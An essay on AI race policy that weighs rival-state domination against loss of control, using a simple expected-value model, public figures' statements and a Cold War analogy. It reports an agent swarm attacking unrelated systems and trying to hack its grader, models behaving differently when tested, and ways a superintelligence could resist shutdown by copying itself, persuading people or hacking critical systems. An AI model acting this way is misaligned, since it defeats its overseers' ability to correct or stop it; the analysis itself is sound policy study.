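# Rival-State Domination or Loss of Control: Weighing the Two Catastrophes of an AI Race

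## Two ways a race for advanced AI could end badly

An AI race is a competition between states, or between companies based in them, to be first to build artificial intelligence that matches or surpasses humans at most kinds of mental work. The usual example is the rivalry between the United States and China. Whether a state should race depends on two possible disasters. In one, a rival state builds the technology first, keeps control of it and uses it to dominate other states. In the other, someone builds AI that nobody can control. Steps that make the first disaster less likely can make the second more likely, so a government deciding how fast to go needs a way to compare them.

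### Basic terms

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. "Advanced AI" covers AGI and anything stronger, including superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because AI can do AI research. Each generation of systems helps to build the next, so progress may accelerate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American AI laboratory, dates a sharp acceleration of this kind to about the summer of 2026.

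A state or company controls an AI system if it can direct what the system does, correct its mistakes and switch it off. The main obstacle is the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Developers train systems partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but many different goals can produce that behaviour, and developers cannot easily tell which of them a system has acquired. Testing is of limited help because, as Rendall and colleagues note, current systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

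Racing means developing advanced AI as fast as possible to be first, and accepting less time for safety. Restraint means that one state slows or pauses its own development, whatever its rival does. If both states hold back, the restraint is mutual. Restraint can be more or less strict. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models it as a complete, temporary halt. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a milder form, "pacing", which means moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear within a jurisdiction. Amodei's version of pacing lets training continue but gives companies time to align and safeguard each model, and gives outside evaluators time to check that work.

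### What each catastrophe could look like

Rival domination requires a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough for its holder to dominate all others. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company with a commercial interest in staying ahead of Chinese laboratories, describes how such a lead might begin. A laboratory in the rival state trains a model that finds unknown flaws in software and chains them together into attacks. Its government gets the model first and uses it to break into other countries' critical infrastructure. Its army fields new targeting or drone-swarm abilities within weeks. The same models speed up research on computer chips, biotechnology and materials, which widens the lead. The government also comes to depend less on human enforcers at home. Anthropic argues that this dependence has historically limited how far authoritarian rule could reach.

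That is still some way from world domination. Even in the worse of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, China's models remain slightly behind the American ones, and its gains are cyber access, military strength and influence over foreign markets. The largest remaining barrier to domination is nuclear deterrence. Some analysts fear that AI could remove it by finding an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence good enough to stop every missile. Rendall and colleagues report this worry and a reply by the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could work even against superintelligence. If a state did overcome nuclear deterrence, its rule might be very hard to end. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on Amodei's warnings, lists billions of armed autonomous drones and a state with access to everything anyone does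 or says. People under such a government would have few ways to revolt, and the result could be lock-in, a political order that is practically impossible to change.

The picture does not depend on which state is which. Seen from Beijing, the rival that might dominate is the United States.

Loss of control already has a small precedent. In 2026 a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, caused the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, named after the laboratory and AI platform involved. According to Amodei, the agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated its performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could turn the entire internet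 into a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In a full loss of control, AI acts against human wishes and no state or person can stop or correct it, whereas people might still recover from a botnet. Rendall and colleagues explain that trying to shut down a superintelligence might fail because it could achieve almost none of its aims while switched off, and so would have a strong incentive to prevent a shutdown. It could spread copies of itself through the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or hack into critical systems to gain bargaining power. It could even send its source code to a weak foreign government with a promise of world power, a possibility they take from the researcher Lukas Gloor. An AI would not need to hate people to harm them, because it could do so as a by-product of getting energy or materials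 for its own purposes. Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants whose hill is on land that a hydroelectric project is about to flood.

### The grid of outcomes

Sorting the possible endings by who builds advanced AI and who controls it gives four of them.

| Outcome | Who builds advanced AI | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled win | One's own side | One's own side |
| Rival domination | The rival state | The rival state |
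| Loss of control | Anyone | Nobody |
| No advanced AI | Nobody | Does not arise |

The first three rows closely match the outcomes that Roussel and colleagues call a safe win, a safe loss and a catastrophe in their model, a game in which two states each choose to race or to pause. In the third row, it doesn't matter who built the AI. A state that loses control of its AI ruins its rival as well as itself, and a state that has built nothing can still fall victim to someone else's accident.

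The grid is crude in some respects. It counts every controlled win by the rival as domination, but a rival could win, keep control and never dominate anyone, perhaps because spies stole its secrets and it lost its lead. This makes restraint look somewhat more dangerous than it is. The top row is also too simple, since Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. The grid also leaves out war, which they count as a separate danger of racing. A state might attack to prevent its rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and tension over Taiwan, where a large share of the world's advanced chips are made, makes this a practical concern.

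### Why neither policy is the safe one

Racing risks loss of control and restraint risks domination, though matching each policy with only one disaster is too simple. A race leaves less time, money and staff for alignment work, encourages secrecy, and tempts developers to loosen the limits on their systems. Anthropic, which wants the United States to stay ahead, agrees that a neck-and-neck contest would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues cite, objects that a one-sided moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

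But racing can end in domination too. At most one side can win, so a state that races may lose. It may also provoke the contest it fears. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they warn that China may feel compelled to try if American talk of a race takes hold. The United States would then face a faster rival than it otherwise would have.

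Restraint can end in loss of control, because holding back does not by itself make other people's AI safe. When many actors can each take a dangerous step, the least cautious of them decides the outcome, a pattern known as the unilateralist's curse. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. In the long run, better algorithms will probably also make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Even if a state stopped completely, a careless rival or a third party might lose control of a system that the state had declined to build.

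What a government chooses between, then, is two mixtures of the same outcomes.

### A value for each outcome and a chance for each policy

To compare the mixtures, we assign loss of control a value of 0 and a controlled win by one's own side a value of 1. The zero is only a reference point, like zero on the Celsius scale, and does not mean that loss of control is neutral.

Rival domination then has some value d, the domination value. We can estimate a person's d by offering an imaginary choice between certain domination by the rival and a gamble that ends in either a controlled win or loss of control. Someone who is indifferent when the chance of winning is 50% has a d of 0.5. Someone who would refuse the gamble unless that chance exceeded 90% has a d of 0.9, and regards domination as much closer to victory than to losing control. Someone with a d of 0 considers the two catastrophes equally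 bad. A negative d means that domination is worse than loss of control, which would be the view of anyone who meant the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" literally.

Roussel and colleagues use a different scale, but theirs converts easily. They give a safe win the value 1 and a safe loss the value 1 − W, where W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all). Catastrophe has a cost C, which may exceed 1. If catastrophe enters the sum as −C, then

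d = (1 − W + C) / (1 + C).

In a winner-takes-all race, d is 0.5 when C, the cost of the catastrophe, is 1. If C rises to 4, d rises to 0.8, because domination looks more tolerable next to a worse catastrophe. The model assumes that W cannot exceed 1 and that C, as a cost, cannot be negative, so d never falls below 0. It therefore cannot represent a government that would rather lose control of AI than submit to a rival.

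The remaining quantities are probabilities, two for each policy:

- p is the chance of loss of control if one's own side races, whoever's AI is the one that escapes.
- q is the chance of loss of control under restraint, again counting everyone's AI.
- a is the chance that one's own side wins if it races, given that the builder keeps control.
- b is the chance that one's own side wins under restraint, given that the builder keeps control.

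The case for restraint normally assumes that p is larger than q, and the case for racing that a is larger than b. Purely for illustration, p could be 15%, the catastrophic risk that Roussel and colleagues attach to racing, with q at 5%, a at 80% and b at 50%. The chance of a controlled win under racing would then be the 85% chance that the builder keeps control multiplied by 80%, or 68%.

| Policy | Controlled win | Rival domination | Loss of control |
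|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 68% | 17% | 15% |
| Restraint | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |

With these invented figures, racing cuts the chance of domination by almost two thirds and triples the chance of losing control. Whether racing is the better policy depends on d. For any given d, q, a and b, the break-even risk is the value of p at which the two policies are equally good.

The table has no column for the fourth outcome, in which nobody builds advanced AI. One state cannot bring this about by holding back while its rival continues. The outcome matters if both states hold back, or if superintelligence turns out to be impossible.

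### The race in December 2026

American laboratories have produced every frontier model since 2023, according to the capability index of the research group Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Chinese laboratories have often released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models from any country were about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. The gap can be larger on particular skills. In July, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the Chinese model scored 32.2% in a British and American study of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. However, the leaders have many competitors behind them. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*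 (Gul, 2026) counts three American frontier companies and a changing group of dozens in China.

Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed the idea within nine hours. The wider technology industry was split, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026).

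None of this amounts to a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause, partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build AI first. That November essay also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic, which Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is a small case of one-sided restraint, though by a company rather than a state. As a first step between governments, the White House is moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

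## Which outcome race advocates say they fear more

Many people still favour racing despite Amodei's call for a slower pace, for different reasons. Some think AI is very unlikely to escape human control. Some accept that it could, but think a rival's victory is more likely or will come sooner. Others believe a country far ahead of its rivals can be careful. Some might also think submission to a rival would be worse than losing control of AI altogether.

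All four positions support racing, but different evidence would overturn each. In the table below, p and q are again the chances of loss of control under racing and under restraint, and d is the value of rival domination on a scale where loss of control is 0.

| Reason for racing | What it assumes | What would undercut it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control is negligible | p and q are both close to 0 | Evidence that AI can escape control |
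| Domination is likelier or nearer | p is higher than q, but racing cuts the chance of domination by enough to make up for it | A higher p, or signs that racing barely improves the chance of winning |
| Leading makes AI safer | p is lower than q | Evidence that leaders do not use their lead to be careful |
| Domination is worse than loss of control | d is below 0 | Reasons to think life under the rival would be bearable or temporary |

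Few public figures stay in one row.

### Advocates who dismiss loss of control

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), set out the purest version of this position in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and operate, and that it has no motive to kill anyone because evolution has not given it a drive to survive. He also complained that people who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis.

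After setting that danger aside, he called Chinese dominance of AI the "single greatest risk". He wrote that the Communist Party intends to spread its AI around the world through 5G networks, development loans and consumer apps such as TikTok. Under the slogan "We win, they lose", he concluded that the private sector, scientists and governments should together drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance" (Fortune, 2023).

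Andreessen's view that domination is the greater danger depends on his low estimate of the risk of losing control, and his essay gives little idea of how he would choose if he thought both were possible. His argument about motives also misses the usual case for worry, explained in the previous section, that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, whether or not it evolved. This concern was still largely theoretical in 2023, and Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense then because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident makes Andreessen's dismissal of the risk harder to defend now.

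David Sacks, a technology investor and President Trump's former "AI czar", said at an event on the administration's AI plan in July 2025 that the consequences of losing the race were "unthinkable" (Fortune, 2025). The next month, in a post on X quoted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he explained why he did not fear runaway AI. The "doomers", he wrote, had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the best models were clustering around similar scores, overtaking one another with each release and specialising in different skills.

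This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in mid-2025, but it also weakens the case for fearing domination. If the leading models stay close together and keep changing places, a rival that gets ahead for a few months does not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) drew much the same lesson from the post, that fears of one model dominating the others now looked far-fetched. Losing the race could still do harm in other ways, for example to a country's trade or military strength. But Sacks can justify calling a loss unthinkable only if there is a fast take-off, which he denied, or some slower route from a modest lead to domination.

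Sacks wrote that the race was dynamic and that the situation could change. *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode of the All-In Podcast*, a hostile review of the podcast, credits its hosts with agreeing repeatedly that existential risk from AI is real, though it suggests they think the contest is really about jobs and market share. It is therefore fairer to say that Sacks considers the risk negligible for now than that he considers it impossible.

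His public warnings in 2026 were mostly about excessive caution. In January he said that pessimism could lose America the race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). In June he put the American lead at six to nine months and said overregulation could throw it away (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). After Amodei's September essay, he told CBS News that he thought the alarm was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, 2026, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

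Even then, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks said the laboratories should slow down if they wished and stop asking for anything in return. He wanted product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do, to discipline developers instead of a system of government approvals. He objects to compulsory restraint but not to a voluntary pause, although both could have the same effect on America's lead.

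### Advocates who think domination is likelier or nearer

Vice President J.D. Vance came close to this position in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and worried that if China did not pause too, Americans could end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese direction.

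Douthat's question assumed that something was already going wrong, which in the table's terms means that p is high, and Vance still could not say that he would stop. This suggests that evidence of danger might not be enough for him without some assurance about China. It does not show that he is indifferent to loss of control, since he did not call the scenario absurd or promise to carry on regardless.

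US House Speaker Mike Johnson raised both concerns in September 2026. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but he also called losing America's edge over China a threat to national security. He proposed a meeting with industry leaders and said nobody needed to panic yet.

It is harder to tell which outcome Trump fears more. ABC News reported that in Ireland on 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, Trump conceded that some guardrails were possible. In the same remarks he said that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen", which is closer to dismissing loss of control than to weighing it. He also suggested that winning would help with the risks. He was consistent only in not wanting to give up the lead over China, because "whoever wins AI wins".

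Trump was more combative the next morning. *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (Chitwood, 2026) quotes a social media post in which he named himself as the only guardrail AI needs and alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He also claimed that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, so he seems to accept that companies might do dangerous things but to deny that new rules or a slower pace would help. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies treat the laboratories' safety concerns as overblown or self-serving.

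Vance, Johnson and Trump gave no probability for either danger in these remarks. This is a serious gap, because the argument depends on how large each danger is. A person can agree that both are real and still favour restraint. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists giving ground to authoritarian regimes among the main ways restraint could do more harm than good, alongside the concentration of power that international controls might bring. Its concern is restraint that cedes ground *unwisely*, which leaves open how much a country could wisely cede.

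### Advocates who want a lead for the sake of safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took both dangers seriously in "Situational Awareness", a June 2024 essay series. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage and thought that liberty would not survive if China's leader, Xi Jinping, got it first. He also described American leadership as the only realistic path to safe AI. In a neck-and-neck race, he argued, nobody would have time for safety. A two-month lead would leave no margin, but a two-year lead could be decisive for safety because the leader could use some of that time to work on alignment.

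Someone who believes this does not have to decide which catastrophe is worse. If leading lowers the chance of both, it is the better choice for almost any value of d. This makes the argument attractive to people who care about safety, but the argument depends heavily on whether a leader would be more careful.

Anthropic's *2028* paper makes a similar case. Anthropic thinks that tighter export controls on chips and action against the copying of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It expects safety talks with China to go best when the American advantage is large, and it doubts that Chinese laboratories would be careful if they got ahead. The paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When the US government's Center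 for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

Those figures are mostly about misuse, and they do not measure how likely a Chinese laboratory's AI is to escape control. Whether a model would help a terrorist does not settle whether it would act on its own or resist being switched off. The figures do show weaker safety practices in China, which is some evidence that a Chinese laboratory would also take less care over alignment.

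Wanting a large lead is also different from wanting to go fast. Anthropic relies heavily on holding China back, and only partly on speeding up at home, where it wants faster adoption of AI. A government could accept Anthropic's argument about leads, tighten chip controls and let its own laboratories take more time. The same argument doesn't support a race that leaves both sides level, an outcome the paper regards as bad for safety. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, whereas Anthropic expects a continuing contest.

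### Does anyone say that domination would be worse?

Many advocates describe domination in extreme terms. Sacks calls losing unthinkable, Vance speaks of enslavement, and Aschenbrenner foresees the end of liberty. But none of the three says in these statements that he would rather lose control of AI than live under the rival. Anthropic is more careful, counting Chinese leadership in AI "among the greatest threats" to a good transition, which allows that other threats may be just as great.

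On an a16z podcast, Sacks said that the real danger of AI was the one in George Orwell's *1984*, not the one in *The Terminator*, according to *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*, from the conservative website The Western Journal. He was saying which danger is real and was not asked which would be the lesser if both were, so the remark is not a direct ranking, though it sounds like one. The Orwellian AI he described, which lies and rewrites history to suit people in power, could also come from his own country.

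People probably avoid stating the view outright for several reasons. A full loss of control would ruin the speaker's own country along with the rival, so it is awkward to say in public that one would prefer it. People also don't need to hold the view to support racing. Someone who puts d at 0.5, well above loss of control, can still favour racing if p is low enough or if racing greatly improves the chance of winning. A negative d matters mainly for people who would keep racing when the risk of losing control is very high, and strong language about China is not enough to show that a person would.

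### How Amodei's position changed

Amodei's 2026 essays show how one person weighed the two dangers over several months. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) asked for modest intervention. He warned against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He stressed that sceptics might be right and that regulation often backfires. He wrote that much stronger action might one day be warranted, but only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed at the time.

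He was blunter about authoritarian states. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him saying that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies me". He called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and described it as an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state. He ranked AI companies next among the actors to worry about, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one.

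*On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the essay, includes an objection to the essayist's demand for evidence. The objection refers to AI 2027, a forecast written as a story, in which early systems are mostly aligned and only a later, more capable one turns against its makers. If real development went that way, the strongest evidence would not exist until someone had built the dangerous system, so waiting for proof could mean waiting too long.

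In June Amodei published another essay, "Policy on the AI Exponential". According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he complained that policy was moving too slowly for the technology, and Anthropic called for binding audits of the most advanced models. The same publications presented AI as a strategic weapon for states. He was now asking for more regulation, but had not yet made slower AI progress his main demand.

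By September, Amodei had written that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models, because of AI's growing role in its own development and the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He also thought extra time had become more useful, because current models are rich material for alignment research, whereas studying the models of 2023 was, he suggested, like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

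Amodei did roughly what he had said in January he would do. New evidence persuaded him that loss of control was more likely, or closer, and that a delay would do more good. In the table's terms, he raised his estimates of p and of how much a slower pace could lower it. His September argument doesn't require a new view of how bad Chinese domination would be.

Amodei hardly changed his position on China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the September passage in which he agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. He expects projects associated with the Communist Party to take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. If they escape those risks, he thinks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wants democracies to slow down only as much as their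 lead allows. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

China's commerce ministry criticised the essay. A freelance policy adviser's letter to the Singaporean newspaper The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argues that it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called the country authoritarian and a grave danger. The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a shared threat, but concedes that the study did not cover the leaders who would negotiate. Amodei's plan ends with global coordination, so the way he describes the danger from China may make it harder to reduce the risk of losing control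 of AI.

### Have advocates shown that a rival's lead would mean domination?

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei's claim about China is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. An advantage matters if it lets one side do something that the other cannot detect, counter or recover from. A higher leaderboard ranking may not matter, particularly if another company regains the position a month later.

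He adds that models do not build drones by themselves. An army of drones also needs minerals, factories, energy, engineers, supply chains and military units that know how to use it, and a state with the best model could still be weaker in several of these. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* disputes a different step in the argument. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from their government's use of AI, and the essay objects that authoritarian rule at home does not make a country a threat to others.

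Anthropic's paper answers some of this. It says the Chinese army already puts models to military use, buying commercial AI that includes DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and supporting cyberattacks. It says China also uses AI beyond its borders, exporting surveillance technology that helps other autocrats suppress dissent and hacking foreign companies and governments. Anthropic agrees with Bauschard that having the best model is not enough, because a country with slightly weaker AI could come out ahead by putting it to work faster throughout its economy and security services.

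These answers make a strong case that a Chinese lead would harm other countries, but a weaker one that it would lead to domination. Powerful states already sell surveillance systems and break into networks without ruling the world. To show that a lead would bring a decisive strategic advantage, an advocate has to explain why it would last, why countermeasures would fail and how the leader would overcome nuclear deterrence. Anthropic partly explains why a lead would last by pointing out that more computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments and that better models help to build their successors. At present this favours the United States, and it would help China only if China first overcame its shortage of chips.

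Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI may escape human control and then assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. This is less convincing, because the passage Bauschard quotes has Amodei saying that Chinese projects might fail at alignment, and that if they succeeded, they could use the resulting AI against democracies. Both are reasons to dislike a Chinese lead, but the more likely Chinese AI is to escape control, the less likely China is to dominate anyone with it, so an advocate cannot treat both dangers as highly likely.

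Advocates face a similar complaint about their confidence that AI will stay under control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei's November essay asserts, more than it argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If that confidence is misplaced, the American lead Amodei wants to protect is worth less than he supposes.

### What opinion polls can show

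Most polls on AI cover one danger at a time. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the uncontrolled development of AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or wanted none ever, and only 5% favoured fast and unregulated development. The results show that many people are worried, but not what they would accept to avoid the danger, because respondents could have imagined that every country would stop. In a poll that asked only about falling behind China, respondents could similarly ignore the risk of losing control of AI, so the same person could express worry in both polls.

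Some surveys ask people to choose. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked American voters in 2024 whether they preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" or "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" in order to be "the first country to get extremely powerful AI". Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. However, the question described that approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so people who feared China also had a reason to choose it.

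Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, used more neutral wording in a 2025 survey. They found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The question presented slower development as the drawback of keeping rules, but left out the possibility that a rival might win because of it. "Safety and data security" also covers much more than loss of control, including the protection of personal information.

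None of these questions measures d. A person may choose caution because they think rival domination would be bearable, or because they think it would be terrible but unlikely. To tell these reasons apart, a pollster would have to ask how likely each outcome is and, separately, which one the respondent would choose if one of them were certain to happen.

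## How bad rival domination would be compared with loss of control

If one of the two catastrophes were certain, a person's choice between them would depend on how they imagined each. Domination could mean taking orders from a foreign government for thirty years or living under its police forever. Loss of control could mean that everyone dies, or that an AI nobody chose runs the world tolerably well. Two people can give very different values of d just because they imagine different outcomes.

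### What domination could amount to

How bad domination by a rival would be depends on how far the rival's power reaches, how harshly the rival uses it, and whether its rule can ever end.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" to mean an advantage that allows complete world domination. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz doubts that even a very large technological lead would give a state that much power. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to get the governments it wanted there. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have Stone Age technology, yet they have violently resisted outsiders' attempts to make contact. A state that won the AI race might be able to win a war with heavy losses, or negotiate better terms, without being able to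 decide how other countries live.

These examples are less reassuring than they seem, because Mateusz is asking whether a state could impose its values without doing unacceptable moral harm. Industrial countries could easily overrun North Sentinel if they wanted the island and were willing to kill its inhabitants. The limits on a dominant state's reach therefore protect people least from the cruellest rulers, whose scruples would not hold them back.

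How harshly a rival state would rule is hard to predict because it depends on what its rulers want. They might leave other countries alone as long as those countries built no weapons or advanced AI of their own, or they might plunder or persecute them. Advanced AI also changes the incentives. A government with machines to do its work has less reason to exploit people, but also less reason to keep them healthy, educated and content.

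The harm from rival domination grows with how long it lasts. A thirty-year occupation is terrible for the people who live through it but takes up a small part of history. If the rival's rule is locked in, its faults will affect every later generation.

### What loss of control could amount to

AI could take power without causing extinction, the outcome most people have in mind. People might then live only in whatever space the AI had no use for, with no say in what happened to it. Or the AI's goals might happen to allow people good lives. Someone who thinks AI systems could have worthwhile experiences may even see some value in a world without people.

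The zero on the scale stands for the average of these possibilities, weighted by how likely each of them is. If D, L and W are the values of domination, loss of control and a controlled win on any common scale, then

d = (D − L) / (W − L).

The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Extinction has a value of 0, and a controlled win has a value of 100.

| Catastrophe | Form it takes | Value | Chance of this form |
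|---|---|---|---|
| Rival domination | Temporary | 80 | 50% |
| Rival domination | Permanent but mild | 40 | 40% |
| Rival domination | Permanent and cruel | −60 | 10% |
| Loss of control | Extinction | 0 | 60% |
| Loss of control | Survival without power | 10 | 30% |
| Loss of control | Tolerable future run by AI | 70 | 10% |

Domination averages 50 and loss of control 10, so d is 40 / 90, or about 0.44. If loss of control always meant extinction, d would rise to 0.5. If domination were always permanent, with the mild form still four times as likely as the cruel one, domination would average only 20 and d would fall to 0.11. With these numbers, d depends far more on whether the rival's rule can end than on whether a few people survive an AI takeover.

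### "Red or dead"

People argued about a similar choice during the Cold War. "Better dead than red" became a popular anti-communist slogan in the United States in the late 1950s, and supporters of nuclear disarmament reversed it to "better red than dead". People often credit the reversed version to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, although he attributed it to West German friends of peace. Russell himself wrote in 1958 that if the only alternatives were Communist domination and human extinction, domination was the lesser evil.

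During a crisis over Berlin, Britain's Gallup poll asked people to choose between Communist rule and nuclear war. According to Time magazine, 31% said they would rather be Red than dead, 21% preferred nuclear war, and 48% refused to answer. About 60% of those who answered therefore chose Communist rule. Time called the question loaded, and the refusals suggest that many respondents agreed. Only 3% of Britons thought they had a good chance of surviving an all-out nuclear war.

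Americans seem to have answered differently. *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibit about Cold War civil defence, reports that 82% preferred nuclear war to communism in 1961, but it is a weak source, and the wording of the question would matter a great deal. There is better evidence for the general picture in *The Shadow Of Death*, a book chapter on American expectations of nuclear war at the time of the Cuban Missile Crisis. It says that many Americans regarded such a war as an acceptable risk in the struggle against Communism, an attitude the historian Marc Trachtenberg has called the "heroic" phase. The chapter also explains that people had only a hazy idea of what a nuclear war would be like, pieced together from news reports, films, novels and civil defence propaganda.

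By 1984 public opinion had changed. *Public mood*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, cited surveys in which Americans thought their country could neither win nor survive a nuclear exchange. These surveys did not ask people to choose between war and communism, but they suggest that some of the earlier willingness to fight depended on believing the country would survive. Someone who imagines loss of control as a temporary disruption to the internet may similarly be underestimating the harm.

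### McMahan's argument from future generations

The most careful treatment of the choice came from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986). He thought that the usual debate was too narrow. Someone who says "better dead than red" may be expressing only a personal preference, or at most a view about their own country, and forgetting everyone else in the world and everyone not yet born. His own argument runs as follows:

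1. Nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for future generations, for people in the United States and its allies, and for everyone else, including the Soviets.
2. It is therefore considerably more important to prevent nuclear war than to prevent Soviet domination.
3. Nuclear deterrence will probably prevent Soviet domination, but it carries a significant risk of nuclear war, even within about 30 years.
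4. If the United States gave up its nuclear weapons and relied on other defences, nuclear war would become less likely and Soviet domination more likely. The second change would not be significantly larger than the first.
5. Any other bad effects of disarming would not be enough to tip the balance.
6. It is worth making a very bad outcome less likely even if a significantly less bad one becomes more likely, as long as the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease and there are no side effects large enough to outweigh the gain.
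7. Disarming would therefore be better than the existing policy.

McMahan allowed that keeping a much smaller arsenal might be even better than disarming. He also noted that the same argument applied to the Soviet Union.

McMahan's case for the first step starts with the people then alive. A nuclear war between the superpowers would be unlikely to stay limited and would probably kill most people in the countries fighting it. Most of them would have found life under Soviet rule worth living, as most people already under it did. He replied to those who put liberty above life that nuclear war overrides the wishes of everyone who would rather live under the Soviets than die, whereas Soviet rule would not force anyone to go on living. War would not preserve the survivors' liberty either, because any government that emerged afterward would almost certainly be authoritarian. People in neutral countries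 might also die or live under similar governments. He thought that for many of them, a world under Moscow might be no worse than the one they already had, and asked whether a dissident would be better off in the Poland of the 1980s or in Iran under the Shah.

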